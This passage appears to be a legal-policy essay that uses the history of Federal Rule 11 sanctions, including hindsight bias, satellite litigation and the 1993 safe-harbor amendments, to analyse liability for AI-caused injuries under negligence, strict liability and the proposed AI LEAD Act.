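According to Willging, a defendant's lawyer would ask for sanctions in a line at the end of a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff's lawyer would ignore the line, since arguing that a claim was wrong but not frivolous is a poor way to defend it. The judge would then grant the whole motion, including the sanctions, without asking what research the plaintiff's lawyer had done. One lawyer, used to state courts that routinely denied such requests, was "flabbergasted" by the sanction. Hoffman quotes the law professor Charles Yablon, who compared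 a judge in this position to someone rereading a mystery and noticing clues that had meant nothing the first time.

Experiments suggest that hindsight bias has a large effect. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the psychological research, reports that it routinely distorts judgments of what a defendant did before an accident. In one study the review cites, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those judging in advance, 24% thought the risk justified the cost, while 57% of those who learned that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

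Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a Rule 11 case in which a trial judge had sanctioned a prisoner for a suit over medical treatment. The magistrates read what the appeals court had supposedly decided, then said which result they would have thought most likely beforehand. About 82% of those told that the court had upheld the sanction said they would have predicted that it would be upheld, compared with 28% of those told that the court had thrown it out. The magistrates were predicting an appeal, not judging anyone's care, but applying the *reasonable inquiry* standard requires the same kind of estimate of how clear the answer was at the time.

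The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI developers test their products carelessly. A careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. The careless developers will have about 10 accidents a year and the other 800 about 8. A jury that knows only that a developer had an accident should therefore put the chance of carelessness at 10 in 18, or 56%, instead of 20%. But if the jury has already seen complete records of the testing, it learns much less from the accident about how careful the developer was. Inferring carelessness from an accident is therefore most useful when records are missing. It is most likely to mislead when the evidence of care is good and the injury is terrible.

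Appeals gave some protection against mistakes, at least for lawyers who could afford them. In the published appeals decisions that the Federal Judicial Center collected for 1984 to 1989, courts upheld 108 sanctions and reversed 69, a reversal rate of 39%. They reversed 19% of trial judges' refusals to impose a sanction. This suggests that trial judges erred more often by punishing too much than by punishing too little, although appeals courts may be more likely to publish reversals. In the case files, appeals courts had reversed only four sanctions when the study ended, with 39 appeals still pending.

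In 80% of the 69 reversals, the appeals court disagreed with the decision to sanction. It might hold, for example, that the lawyer had made an adequate inquiry or that the rule didn't cover the conduct. The Center was particularly troubled by the 19% in which the trial judge had misjudged the law and sanctioned a lawyer whose claim or defense was correct. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court required appeals courts to defer more to trial judges on sanctions, so a lower reversal rate after that wouldn't show that trial judges had become more accurate.

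### Where AI cases could be uneven

Hindsight is likely to matter most after an AI disaster, because the probabilities are so small. Suppose that an AI agent schedules maintenance at a chemical plant and can postpone an inspection without asking anyone. Requiring a person to approve each postponement would cost $50,000 a year. The developer has good reason to think that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this would prevent a $200 million explosion, so the requirement is worth only $20,000 a year. By Learned Hand's test, it is reasonable to omit it. But after an explosion, any juror who puts the chance above 1 in 4,000 will find the developer careless. A few years of normal operation are about equally likely at either probability, so the developer has little evidence to change that juror's mind. A court could have the jury decide about care before hearing how many people died, but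 the jurors would still know that something went badly wrong.

State law adds another source of variation. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the United States, but the rules on defects and damages differ from state to state. When more than one court can hear a case, claimants will choose the most favorable one, much as some lawyers moved doubtful cases out of federal court. The AI LEAD Act would reduce these differences but not remove them, because it would let states keep stronger protections. Even a single national law might not achieve much consistency. The 1983 rule had the same wording in every federal court, yet judges in the same district applied it very differently.

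Claimants will also differ in how much they can prove before they sue. Someone who took bad medical advice from a chatbot probably has a record of the conversation. A patient whose hospital used an AI system to decide who should see a doctor first may not know that the system exists, and will not have its test results. If American courts demand specific allegations about a model's design at the start, the patient will face the problem that Pratt described, and similar injuries will lead to different results depending on who kept the records. The EU's new disclosure duties and presumptions address this directly, and some American judges may allow discovery on a fairly general complaint. The AI LEAD Act's provision for inferring a defect would help only claimants who could already show what kind of accident it was.

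Small deployers can do less than large developers to make an AI tool safe. A rural clinic can check whether a tool's advice looks sensible, but it can't retrain the model or test it on a million cases. Judge William Schwarzer, whom Kassin quotes, similarly said that failing to cite an unfavorable precedent might be excusable in an inexperienced lawyer working alone and serious misconduct in one from a large, well-equipped firm. Negligence law normally doesn't excuse inexperience, but it can consider what information a defendant had and what a precaution would have cost. A jury could therefore reasonably expect much more testing from the developer than from the clinic.

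Under the 1983 rule, judges could also allow for such differences by keeping a single standard and adjusting the penalty. Kassin gave judges one of two versions of a clearly frivolous tax case, in which the plaintiffs either had a lawyer or represented themselves. The judges were about equally likely to award fees in both versions, but tended to award less against the plaintiffs without a lawyer. Courts can't easily do this in an injury case, because compensation has to match the victim's loss. If the clinic is liable for a patient's $2 million injury, it owes $2 million regardless of its size. It may also have to settle a claim that it could have defeated, because it can't afford the expert witnesses.

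### Whether strict liability would be more consistent

Strict liability seems like a good way to remove much of this inconsistency, because courts would no longer have to judge the developer's care in hindsight. The size of the improvement would depend on what else the claimant has to prove.

Say that a claimant must prove both carelessness and causation. A lenient court would find carelessness with a probability of 20% and a severe one with a probability of 80%. The table shows the claimant's chance of winning in each court, first when the cause is fairly clear and then when the courts differ as much about causation as they do about care:

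| Chance of finding causation (lenient, severe) | Chance of winning under negligence | Chance of winning under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 90% | 16% to 72% | 80% to 90% |
| 20%, 80% | 4% to 64% | 20% to 80% |

Strict liability reduces the gap between the courts from 56 percentage points to 10 when the cause is clear, but the gap is 60 points under either rule when the cause is disputed. If logs show that an AI agent turned off a freezer and the fish then spoiled, there may be little left to dispute. If someone died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, strict liability would not resolve the hardest question, which is whether the chatbot caused the death. Hindsight can also distort judgments about causes, because people who know the outcome may think that earlier events led directly to it.

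Laws called strict also usually require a defect. Where claimants must show a reasonable alternative design, the jury still weighs a precaution against a risk after the accident. The European test of what safety people are entitled to expect avoids this weighing, but two judges could easily disagree about how often people should expect a medical chatbot to get a dose wrong. Judges would keep much of their discretion, as they did when sanctions became mandatory.

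Strict liability would be most predictable if the law attached it to events that anyone can recognize. For example, a legislature could make developers liable whenever an AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account or publishes private medical records. Courts would then have little to interpret, though a developer would sometimes have to pay for an accident that it could not reasonably have prevented. Such a list would be much harder to write for a chatbot's advice, because people disagree about which answers are bad and what those answers caused.

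## Disputes over the sanctions themselves

Lawyers had good reason to argue about sanctions, because rulings were hard to predict and a favorable one usually brought in money. One request could lead to briefs, sworn statements, a hearing and an appeal, none of which helped decide the case itself. Lawyers call such side disputes *satellite litigation*. The drafters of the 1983 rule had foreseen the problem. In a note that Hess quotes, they told judges to limit sanctions proceedings to the existing record as far as possible and to allow discovery about sanctions only in extraordinary circumstances.

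### Why lawyers kept asking

Looking only at the money, a request for sanctions was worth making if

qS > k

where q is the chance that the judge grants it, S the award and k the cost of asking. Suppose a defendant's lawyer is already writing a motion to dismiss and needs one more hour, at $150, to add a paragraph about Rule 11. The federal court in Spokane imposed sanctions in response to 17% of requests. With an award of $2,000, a typical sum, the expected gain is 0.17 × $2,000 = $340, more than twice the cost. The request would be worth making at any chance of success above 7.5%.

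Several features of the rule made this calculation favor requesting sanctions. The money usually went to the side that asked. Because judges had to punish every violation, the requesting lawyer didn't need to argue that a violation deserved a penalty. Replying also cost much more than asking. If the target's reply brief and a sworn statement took ten hours, they cost $1,500, ten times as much as the request.

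A sanctions motion was a signed paper, so the rule applied to it too. Hoffman describes lawyers who answered one sanctions motion with another, arguing that the original was groundless. The risk of a counter-motion should have discouraged weak requests, but probably not by much. A 5% chance of having to pay the target $1,500 would add only $75 to the expected cost of a request. In Spokane, sanctions requests from 1983 to 1990 targeted 112 papers. Of these, 43 were motions, most commonly sanctions motions.

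Spokane also offers some evidence that lawyers considered their chances of success when deciding whether to seek sanctions. In 1990 the federal court granted 29% of requests and the state court 8%. The state court received nearly six times as many new civil cases, but lawyers raised Rule 11 in only 45 of its cases, compared with 28 in federal court. One lawyer told Hess that a sanctions motion in state court would usually waste time and money. However, the two courts heard different kinds of cases, which may explain part of the difference.

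In Hess's survey, 63% of federal practitioners and four of the six federal judges agreed that lawyers used Rule 11 to harass and intimidate opponents. One lawyer's firm had forbidden its staff to use the rule or threaten to. Another lawyer described refusing all favors to opponents who constantly cited it and insisting on having everything in writing.

### One dispute, from 1983 to 1990

In 1983 Danik, which ran discount menswear stores around Washington, D.C., was fighting a contract suit brought by a subsidiary of Hartmarx, a clothing company. That November, Danik's law firm, Cooter & Gell, filed an antitrust complaint accusing Hartmarx of a nationwide conspiracy to fix prices and to sell through one exclusive retailer in each major city. Hartmarx asked the judge to dismiss the complaint and impose sanctions. The U.S. Supreme Court described the later proceedings in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx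 Corp* (1990).

Cooter & Gell defended itself with three sworn statements about its research, which consisted mainly of telephone calls to salespeople at menswear stores in New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. The firm had inferred from these calls that only one store in each major American city sold Hart, Schaffner & Marx suits. In April 1984 it gave notice that it was dropping the complaint. The judge heard argument on sanctions in June, and the dismissal took effect in July.

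The judge then did nothing about the sanctions motion for three and a half years. In December 1987 he asked Hartmarx for a statement of its costs, and Hartmarx claimed $61,917.99. Two months later he found the firm's research grossly inadequate. The firm had not looked into one of the brands named in the complaint, and its research in four eastern cities could not support a claim about the whole country. He ordered the firm to pay $21,452.52 and Danik to pay $10,701.26, together about half of what Hartmarx had claimed.

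In 1989 an appeals court upheld the sanctions, ruled that Hartmarx could also recover its legal fees for the appeal, and sent the case back to the trial judge to set the amount. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in February 1990 and decided it that June. The antitrust suit had lasted eight months and ended without a ruling on its merits, but the dispute over whether the firm should have filed it continued for almost six more years. The rule's supporters could argue that the sanction was justified because a nationwide accusation needs more support than calls to stores in four cities. Even so, the two sides may well have spent more on the dispute than the $32,153.78 at stake.

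### What the U.S. Supreme Court had to settle

In *Cooter & Gell*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge could impose sanctions even after a plaintiff had dropped the suit, because the violation was complete when the lawyer filed the paper. The Court reasoned that lawyers would lose their incentive to investigate before filing if dropping a suit erased the violation. Only Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed on this point. The ruling may have protected the rule's deterrent effect, but it also meant a lawyer who realized a claim was bad could not end the sanctions dispute by dropping it.

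On the other two questions, the Court tried to limit satellite litigation. Cooter & Gell wanted appeals courts to decide afresh whether a lawyer had broken the rule, but the Court told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge, partly to discourage marginal appeals. It also held that the rule did not cover legal fees for an appeal. Otherwise, a lawyer who lost an appeal would owe a new sum and might appeal that too. People defending an award might have to spend all of it on the appeal, but the Court accepted this because American litigants normally pay their own lawyers.

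Lawyers also disputed who had to pay. *Supreme Court Review* (1990) explains that in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Court held the individual lawyer who signed a paper responsible for it, rather than the lawyer's partners or firm. Cooter & Gell might have used this ruling to shift its own sanction to the two lawyers who had signed the complaint, but the firm had not raised the argument in time, so the Court refused to consider it.

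In *Business Guides* (1991), the case about planted errors in a directory, the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that clients who sign court papers must make a reasonable inquiry, as lawyers must. The ruling made lawyers and clients more likely to blame each other. The article *Rule 11 Report* (1991) focuses on the decision's possible effects on their relationship. *Willy v. Coastal Corporation* (1992) established that a sanction could stand even if the trial court turned out to have had no power to hear the lawsuit.

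These decisions came six to nine years after the rule took effect, so for most of the time it was in force, lawyers could argue about basic questions such as whether a firm had to pay for one partner's mistake. The decisions settled those questions for every federal court, but judges still had to decide in each case whether the lawyer had investigated enough.

### An avalanche or a few percent

Hoffman writes that Rule 11 produced an "avalanche" of satellite litigation and cites nearly 7,000 reported decisions in less than ten years. The Federal Judicial Center estimated that Rule 11 activity would arise in only 2.0% to 3.1% of cases in the five districts it studied. These figures are compatible because, with about 250,000 federal civil cases filed a year, the five-district rates imply 5,000 to 7,750 affected cases in each year's filings, or at least 50,000 in a decade.

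The number of reported decisions could easily understate the volume of disputes. Hoffman notes that, according to the task force that studied the Third Circuit, fewer than 40% of Rule 11 decisions there were published or available in the main legal databases. But passing mentions of the rule can also inflate such counts. Only 1,181 of the 2,690 trial and appeals court opinions that the Center's searches found dealt with a sanctions issue. If the share is similar among the 7,000 decisions, only about 3,000 of them did.

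Divided among the 751 federal trial judges whom the Center surveyed, the estimate comes to between seven and ten cases per judge each year. This is close to Hess's figure for Spokane, where each federal judge handled about nine requests in 1990. Those nine requests typically produced

- fifteen briefs, with about four pages each on Rule 11
- seven sworn statements, averaging four pages plus nine pages of exhibits
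- five hearings, all limited to oral argument, four of which also dealt with another motion

Disputes over Rule 11 sanctions probably took a judge a few days a year. In the five districts the Federal Judicial Center studied, written opinions devoted an average of only 1.2 to 2.5 pages to the rule. Judges in northern Georgia wrote the most about it, 260 pages in about three and a half years. "Avalanche" is a poor description of that workload but a reasonable one of the change from the 1938 rule, under which Risinger found 19 genuine motions in 38 years.

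Lawyers encountered the rule much more often than it led to sanctions. In the 1991 survey that Kritzer and Zemans analyzed, 23.3% of lawyers had worked in the previous year on a case in which someone formally proposed sanctions and the court imposed none, three times the share who had been in a case with a sanction. In addition, 34.3% had been in a case in which lawyers raised a possible violation with each other only outside court. Such warnings were more common in districts dominated by a very large city (41.8%) than in mostly rural ones (24.1%). These figures include both the lawyers who made the requests and threats and those who received them.

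A low rate per case and a high rate per lawyer are easy to reconcile. If each case has a chance r of involving Rule 11, a lawyer with n cases has a chance of

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of meeting it at least once. With r at 2.5% and twelve cases, this is 26%. Many federal cases also end quickly without any dispute, which lowers the rate per case but has little effect on active litigators.

Private warnings may have been the cheapest way to enforce the rule. A letter that persuades an opponent to drop a groundless claim saves both sides money and requires no work from a judge. But a letter can just as easily scare an opponent into dropping a sound claim. Judges also gave informal warnings, and the federal judges in Spokane thought theirs had worked in 59 of 64 instances.

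### What the disputes cost

In the Center's five districts, targets filed written replies to 65% to 74% of the requests. The share that judges never ruled on ranged from 15% in northern Georgia to 36% in the District of Columbia. The Center suggests that judges put off ruling until they had resolved the main question, which often settled the sanctions question too, and that some requests were boilerplate that needed no attention. A lawyer might still have had to answer such a request, and perhaps explain it to a worried client.

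In the Center's survey, 95% of 534 judges said that at least some requests were themselves groundless. "At least some" is a low bar, but 31% said that many or most were. About two thirds said that a request created a conflict of interest between lawyer and client in at least a few cases, since each could try to make the other pay. The judges also assessed how requests affected relations between opposing lawyers and the chances of settlement:

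| Judges' assessment | Opposing lawyers' behavior | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Usually made it worse or less likely | 50.3% | 20.3% |
| Usually made it better or more likely | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| Helped in some cases, hurt in others | 34.0% | 31.7% |
| No effect | 7.9% | 37.1% |

The settlement figures come from a correction. The Center had first printed that 50.3% of judges thought requests impeded settlement, repeating the numbers for lawyers' behavior by mistake. With the corrected figures, the evidence that the rule obstructed settlements is weak. There is better evidence that it made lawyers more hostile to each other, because 63% of federal practitioners in Spokane agreed with the judges on this. (Hoffman presents the Center's finding as the view of judges and lawyers, but the Center surveyed only judges.)

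Even so, 72% of 452 judges said the rule's benefits outweighed the time they spent on it. This is significant support from the people who had to decide the motions, but the question covered only judges' time and not the parties' legal bills, which were probably the larger cost. In Spokane, most lawyers who saw any effect on the cost or length of lawsuits thought the rule had increased them.

### Similar disputes in AI cases

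Suits over injuries caused by AI will raise preliminary questions, such as whether software is a product. Unlike sanctions disputes, these questions are part of the case, and a court often can't avoid them. But they can also take a lot of time and money without helping anyone learn why the victim was hurt. The incentive to raise them is also stronger than in sanctions disputes. A defendant facing a $2 million claim gains $100,000 on average from an argument with a 5% chance of ending the case, far more than most arguments cost to make.

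OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service is the best-known example so far. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle whether AI is a product or a service for claims under it by treating every AI system as a product. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says this also rules out a defense under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That may be too confident, because the bill never mentions Section 230. The bill would also create a new dispute over what counts as AI, because its definition covers software that uses almost any computational method, "dynamic or static", to support predictions or decisions. A thermostat with a fixed formula might qualify. Claimants can recover legal fees under the bill, so people injured by ordinary software would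 have a reason to call it AI.

Parties could also dispute who counts as the developer. The bill's definition includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the system. Suppose one company trains a general model, another trains it further on refrigeration records, and a third sells the resulting agent under its own name. All three could be developers, and each would try to blame the others.

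Disputes about *substantial modification* could be even more common. Under the bill, a deployer substantially modifies a system by making a deliberate change that alters its purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that substantial modification is the only exception to a developer's strict liability. Developers have a strong incentive to argue that a deployer changed the system, and to write contracts that authorize as few changes as possible. Deployers will reply that any sensible developer would have expected the change. The exception covers only harm caused *solely* by the modification, so the parties will also argue about what caused the harm.

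*Indemnity*, a right to make someone else cover what you have to pay, leads to disputes between companies. A hospital that pays an injured patient may demand the money back from the developer of its AI tool, but the developer's contract may require the hospital to cover the developer's losses. The Senate bill would make a contract term between developer and deployer unenforceable if it "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the product causes. Courts would have to decide what is unreasonable and whether making the hospital cover the developer's losses counts as limiting liability.

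Insurers may dispute whether a policy applies. Suppose a company's agent uses a language model to adjust freezers, and the fish in them spoils. If the company's policy excludes generative AI, its insurer might argue that the exclusion covers the loss. The payout can also depend on how many accidents occurred. Say one faulty update spoils $40,000 of goods for each of 500 customers, a total of $20 million. The developer's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each accident, with no overall limit. If the update was one accident, the insurer owes $5 million. If each spoiled shipment was a separate accident, it owes 500 × $30,000 = $15 million.

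Trade secrets can delay all of these disputes. A claimant who has to prove that a safer design was possible may need the developer's training data and test results. The developer will object that competitors could learn from them, and the judge may have to examine the documents privately or restrict access to lawyers and experts. Under EU rules, a product is presumed defective when its manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. This gives manufacturers a reason to cooperate, but the parties can still argue about whether the disclosure was complete.

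### What strict liability removes and adds

Moving from negligence to strict product liability changes which of these questions matter:

| Question | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company take reasonable care? | Central | Irrelevant |
| Is the software a product? | Usually irrelevant | Can end the claim |
| Who counts as the developer? | Less important, since any careless company may be liable | Can determine who pays |
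| Did the deployer modify the system? | One fact among many | Can clear the developer or make the deployer liable |
| Does insurance cover the loss? | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| Which trade secrets are relevant? | Records of testing and decisions | Design records, if the claimant must prove a better design |

Strict liability removes the question of reasonable care. This saves a lot of money, because both sides would otherwise pay experts to argue about how much testing was enough. Strict liability should reduce disputes when one company makes a finished product and nobody changes it. When several companies contribute to an AI system, arguments about their roles could use up much of the saving.

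Some of the added disputes should fade. A state's highest court can settle whether chatbots are products for all lower courts in that state, much as *Pavelic & LeFlore* settled whether law firms had to pay sanctions. This could still take years, and other states may decide differently. Courts would have to keep deciding whether a deployer substantially modified a system, because the answer depends on the facts of each case, as it did with reasonable inquiry. The National Law Review also predicts that it will be hard to identify a defect at the time of sale if the system keeps learning afterwards.

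### Dismissing the deployer

The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers would create several of these disputes at once. In the fishmonger example, a storage company's AI agent turned down the cooling and the fishmonger's stock spoiled. Suppose the fishmonger trades as an individual, and so can use the bill, and sues both the software company and the storage company. The storage company, which had changed the agent's instructions to put more weight on saving electricity, asks the court to dismiss the claims against it.

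The judge must grant the request only if the software company is before the court and can pay, and the storage company did not substantially modify or misuse the agent. The court's power over an American software company should be easy to establish. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to sue them, though they might still dispute a particular court's power to hear the case.

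The judge then has to decide whether the new instructions were a substantial modification. If the agent came with a setting for electricity costs, the software company had authorized the change and the storage company should be dismissed. If an employee rewrote hidden instructions so that the agent ignored temperature warnings, the fishmonger has a much better argument. To decide, the judge may need the contract, the software logs and testimony from both companies, which is much of the evidence a trial would require. The storage company could spend a lot of money proving that it shouldn't be in the case.

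The software company's ability to pay could be just as hard to judge. It can easily pay for $40,000 worth of fish. But if the same fault spoiled goods for 500 customers, as in the insurance example, the claims would total $20 million. If the software company had $6 million of its own, it could pay everyone if its insurer owed $15 million, but would be $9 million short if the insurer owed $5 million. The storage company's dismissal could therefore depend on an insurance dispute in which it has no part. The bill also doesn't make clear whether "any likely judgment" means only the fishmonger's claim or all 500.

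If the software company went bankrupt after the dismissal, the fishmonger would want to bring the storage company back into the case. The bill pauses the four-year deadline for suing while a case is pending, but it doesn't clearly provide for reviving a claim against a dismissed deployer. The fishmonger's lawyers would therefore have a reason to oppose any dismissal, even when the storage company had changed nothing.

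The deployer's right to indemnity from the developer would be worth little, because the deployer has to pay in the developer's place only when the developer is insolvent or out of reach. Deployers would do better to demand proof of the developer's insurance before buying the system.

When both companies are responsible, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because *joint and several liability* normally lets the victim collect the whole loss from either defendant. If the storage company caused 30% of the harm and the software company is bankrupt, the fishmonger might collect $12,000 or the full $40,000, depending on whether the court limits the storage company's liability to its portion.

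The storage company may not even get out of the lawsuit, because the fishmonger could still bring the state-law negligence claim over the missing temperature alarm. The storage company would argue that the bill requires the court to dismiss the company from the whole action, including the state claim. If the court agreed, the fishmonger might file the negligence claim again in state court, and two courts would then hear evidence about the same night.

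The clause has the sensible purpose of sparing businesses that merely used an AI system as its developer intended. Congress could achieve most of this with a condition that is easier to check. For example, the court could dismiss the deployer if the developer posts a bond (a guarantee from a bank or insurer to pay up to a fixed sum). The judge would still have to decide whether the deployer had modified the system, but the parties would not need to argue about the developer's finances.

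## The 1993 amendments and safe harbors in AI law

When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges in late 1990, 80% wanted to keep the 1983 rule's wording. They had no specific alternative to compare it with, because the rule's committee didn't propose one until 1991. The new version took effect in December 1993 and is still in force, with only changes of style.

Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas (2010), in *Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11*, trace the committee's reasons through its official notes. Each change answered a particular complaint:

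| Fault of the 1983 rule | 1993 change |
|---|---|
| Judges had to punish every violation | Judges "may" impose a sanction |
| Lawyers had little reason to drop a claim that had gone bad | Opponents must send the lawyer their motion and wait 21 days; if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper, they can't file the motion |
| Paying the opponent's fees had become the usual penalty | Sanctions can't exceed what deters repetition, and money normally goes to the court |
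| Only conduct at the time of signing counted | Lawyers also vouch for a paper whenever they argue for it later |
| Lawyers tacked sanctions requests onto other motions | Opponents must file a separate motion that describes the conduct |
| Some plaintiffs needed facts that only the defendant had | Plaintiffs may allege facts that they say will probably find support after further investigation |
| Clients could have to pay for their lawyers' legal errors | Clients with lawyers can't owe money for a frivolous legal argument |
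| Law firms escaped responsibility for the lawyers who signed | Firms normally share the responsibility |

Under the 1983 rule, dropping a doubtful claim could look like admitting a violation. The 1993 amendments' continuing duty requires a lawyer who learns that a claim is bad to stop pressing it, and the 21-day safe harbor lets the lawyer do so without a penalty. In the packing-machine example, Northfield would send its motion to the lawyer who had sued the wrong manufacturer. The lawyer could check the nameplate and drop the suit within three weeks, and Northfield would recover nothing. But arguing the claim at a hearing after reading the nameplate would break the rule, even if the original inquiry had been reasonable.

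### Penalties that judges avoid imposing

Under the 1983 version of Rule 11, a judge who thought any penalty would be unfair could avoid imposing one by finding that the lawyer's inquiry had been reasonable. Similarly, in eighteenth-century England, when stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings.

A mandatory penalty can deter less than a discretionary one if it makes judges reluctant to find violations. Suppose that 100 lawyers file badly researched papers. If judges must impose a penalty that is usually $6,000, they might find violations in only 30 cases. The expected penalty for a careless lawyer is then 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800. If judges can adjust the penalty, they might find violations in 70 cases, imposing $4,000 in 50 of them and a reprimand in the other 20. The expected penalty rises to $2,000, and the reprimands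 add some further deterrence. Different numbers could easily reverse the result, since a judge who dislikes confrontation can also use discretion to do nothing.

If a judge calls an hour of research adequate in order to spare one lawyer a penalty, the ruling also distorts the law, because the next lawyer can cite it.

An AI law with a high fixed penalty would run the same risk. If the fine for any late incident report were $1 million, an official might avoid imposing it on a developer who filed two days late by deciding that the event was too minor to count as an incident.

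### Justice Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the amendments would make Rule 11 "toothless". He dissented when the U.S. Supreme Court sent them to Congress in April 1993, and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him. Yablon (2004), in *Hindsight, Regret, and Safe Harbors in Rule 11 Litigation*, quotes Scalia's prediction that people would file reckless papers "secure in the knowledge that they have nothing to lose", because they could withdraw the papers if anyone objected. Scalia also expected fewer objections, because opponents would rarely receive money. He thought it made little sense to weaken a rule that most trial judges wanted to keep.

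Yablon's analysis helps to show who might take advantage of the safe harbor. He divides people who file groundless claims into four types:

- "tricksters", who know the claim is worthless and hope for a settlement
- "Don Quixotes", who are committed to a cause or irrational
- "slackers", who haven't bothered to investigate
- "gamblers", who file a long shot in the hope that evidence will turn up

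Only slackers and gamblers are likely to regret a filing and withdraw it, and Yablon thinks only gamblers really gain from being able to.

Suppose a lawyer has a claim worth $90,000 and a 10% chance that the defendant's documents will prove it. The lawyer would earn $30,000 if they did, and finding out costs $2,000, so the expected gain is 0.1 × $30,000 − $2,000 = $1,000. If the lawyer also faced a 25% risk of a $6,000 sanction under the 1983 rule when the documents showed nothing, the expected sanction would be 0.9 × 0.25 × $6,000 = $1,350, and the lawyer would turn the case down. With a safe harbor, the lawyer files, looks at the documents and withdraws if they don't help.

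If ten lawyers do this, one client recovers $90,000 that would otherwise have been lost. The nine other defendants might spend $5,000 each, or $45,000 in total, on groundless claims. Scalia was concerned about those nine, who would get nothing back. Supporters of the 1993 rule think it is worse for a valid claim never to reach court. The rule probably does encourage some groundless suits of this kind, but that harm has to be weighed against the sound claims that lawyers gave up under the old rule.

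### Fewer motions

Scalia was right that there would be fewer objections. Yablon searched a legal database for federal trial court opinions that mentioned sanctions near the words "Rule 11". He found 547 from 1992, 387 from 1994 and 251 from 2002. The search picked up passing mentions as well as real disputes, but passing mentions should have been about as common before the change as after it. A Chicago law firm counted 34% fewer sanctions motions in the first year, and one Chicago judge who had heard dozens of Rule 11 cases a year had received no such motions.

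This is partly because money awards became harder to get, but Yablon thinks timing mattered too. Because the target of a sanctions motion must have a chance to withdraw the filing, an opponent can no longer wait until the judge has rejected a claim and then ask for sanctions. This reduces hindsight bias, which makes attacking a weak but honest claim less rewarding. Some bias remains because a judge can receive the motion in time and still decide it after dismissing the case.

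Some disputes moved from Rule 11 to other grounds for sanctions. Hoffman cites research by Danielle Kie Hart, who found that judges imposed more sanctions after 1993 under their inherent powers and under a separate law against needlessly prolonging a case. The safe harbor also led to arguments about procedure. According to Berman and colleagues, federal courts in New York refuse even justified sanctions if the party seeking them didn't serve a formal motion and wait the full 21 days.

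It is harder to tell whether groundless filings increased. In the summer of 1995, Shapard, Cort and colleagues, in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, asked judges and lawyers how the problem had changed since the amendments. Among judges, 9% said it had grown, 14% said it had shrunk and 68% saw no change. Even among defendants' lawyers, who had the most reason to complain, only 10% said it had grown. Yablon also looked through the websites of three organizations that had campaigned for lawsuit reform and found that they had mostly lost interest in frivolous suits and were much more worried about suits that plaintiffs were winning. This evidence gives little support to Scalia's prediction, though none of it is a count of groundless filings.

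### Did judges learn or just get used to it?

Rauma and Willging (2005), in *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*, asked 400 federal trial judges which version of the rule they preferred, and 70% replied. Of those who answered the question, 87% chose the 1993 rule, 5% chose the 1983 rule, and 4% chose a bill then before Congress that would have made sanctions mandatory again.

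About half of the judges surveyed in 2005 had joined the bench after 1991 and had little or no experience of the 1983 rule, so the preference for the 1993 rule may not come from having tried both. Judges also seem to approve of whatever rule they have. In 1990, 80% wanted to keep the 1983 rule in its present form, and in 2005, 81% said that the 1993 rule was "just right as it now stands". Judges in 1990 also could not vote for the 1993 text. Among the 12.5% who wanted some new amendment, the most common request was for discretionary sanctions.

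The best evidence comes from judges who had worked under both versions. The 1995 survey included only judges appointed before the amendments, and the 2005 survey reported such judges separately:

| Judges' view | 1995, appointed before the amendments | 2005, appointed before 1992 | 2005, appointed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1993 rule is just right | 52% | 71% | 89% |
| The rule should deter more groundless filings | 32% | 21% | 7% |
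| Sanctions should be mandatory | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Support the safe harbor | 70% | 78% | 91% |
| Groundless litigation is at least a moderate problem | 40% | 21% | 11% |

Judges with experience of both rules became more favorable to the 1993 rule over ten years. In 2005, 83% preferred it and only 7% preferred the 1983 rule. This gradual change suggests that they didn't simply favor whichever rule was in force. Most judges in both surveys also disagreed with part of the 1993 rule, which makes compensation exceptional. They thought sanctions should compensate the opponent as well as deter.

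This looks more like learning than attachment to the existing rule, but after ten years the judges may also have become used to it. They may also have been defending their own discretion against Congress. Only judges took part in 2005, not the lawyers who also had to work under the rule. When Shapard and colleagues asked lawyers in 1995, 80% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 61% of defendants' lawyers supported the safe harbor. Majorities in both groups of lawyers are better evidence for the amendment than near-unanimity among judges.

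In 1990, judges who had used the rule for seven years overwhelmingly approved of it, but most of those who stayed on the bench long enough later preferred something else. This is a reason for caution when asking officials whether an AI liability law works.

### Mandatory sanctions for securities cases

Republicans in Congress tried for more than twenty years to bring back mandatory sanctions. The House of Representatives passed bills in 1995, 2004, 2005, 2013, 2015 and 2017, most of them called the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act, but the Senate never passed one. The 2004 bill was harsher than the 1983 rule because it would have made compensation compulsory and suspended lawyers for a year after three violations. Only 11% of the judges in the 2005 survey could recall a lawyer with that many violations. 40% expected the drawbacks of the suspensions to outweigh the benefits, while 25% expected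 the opposite.

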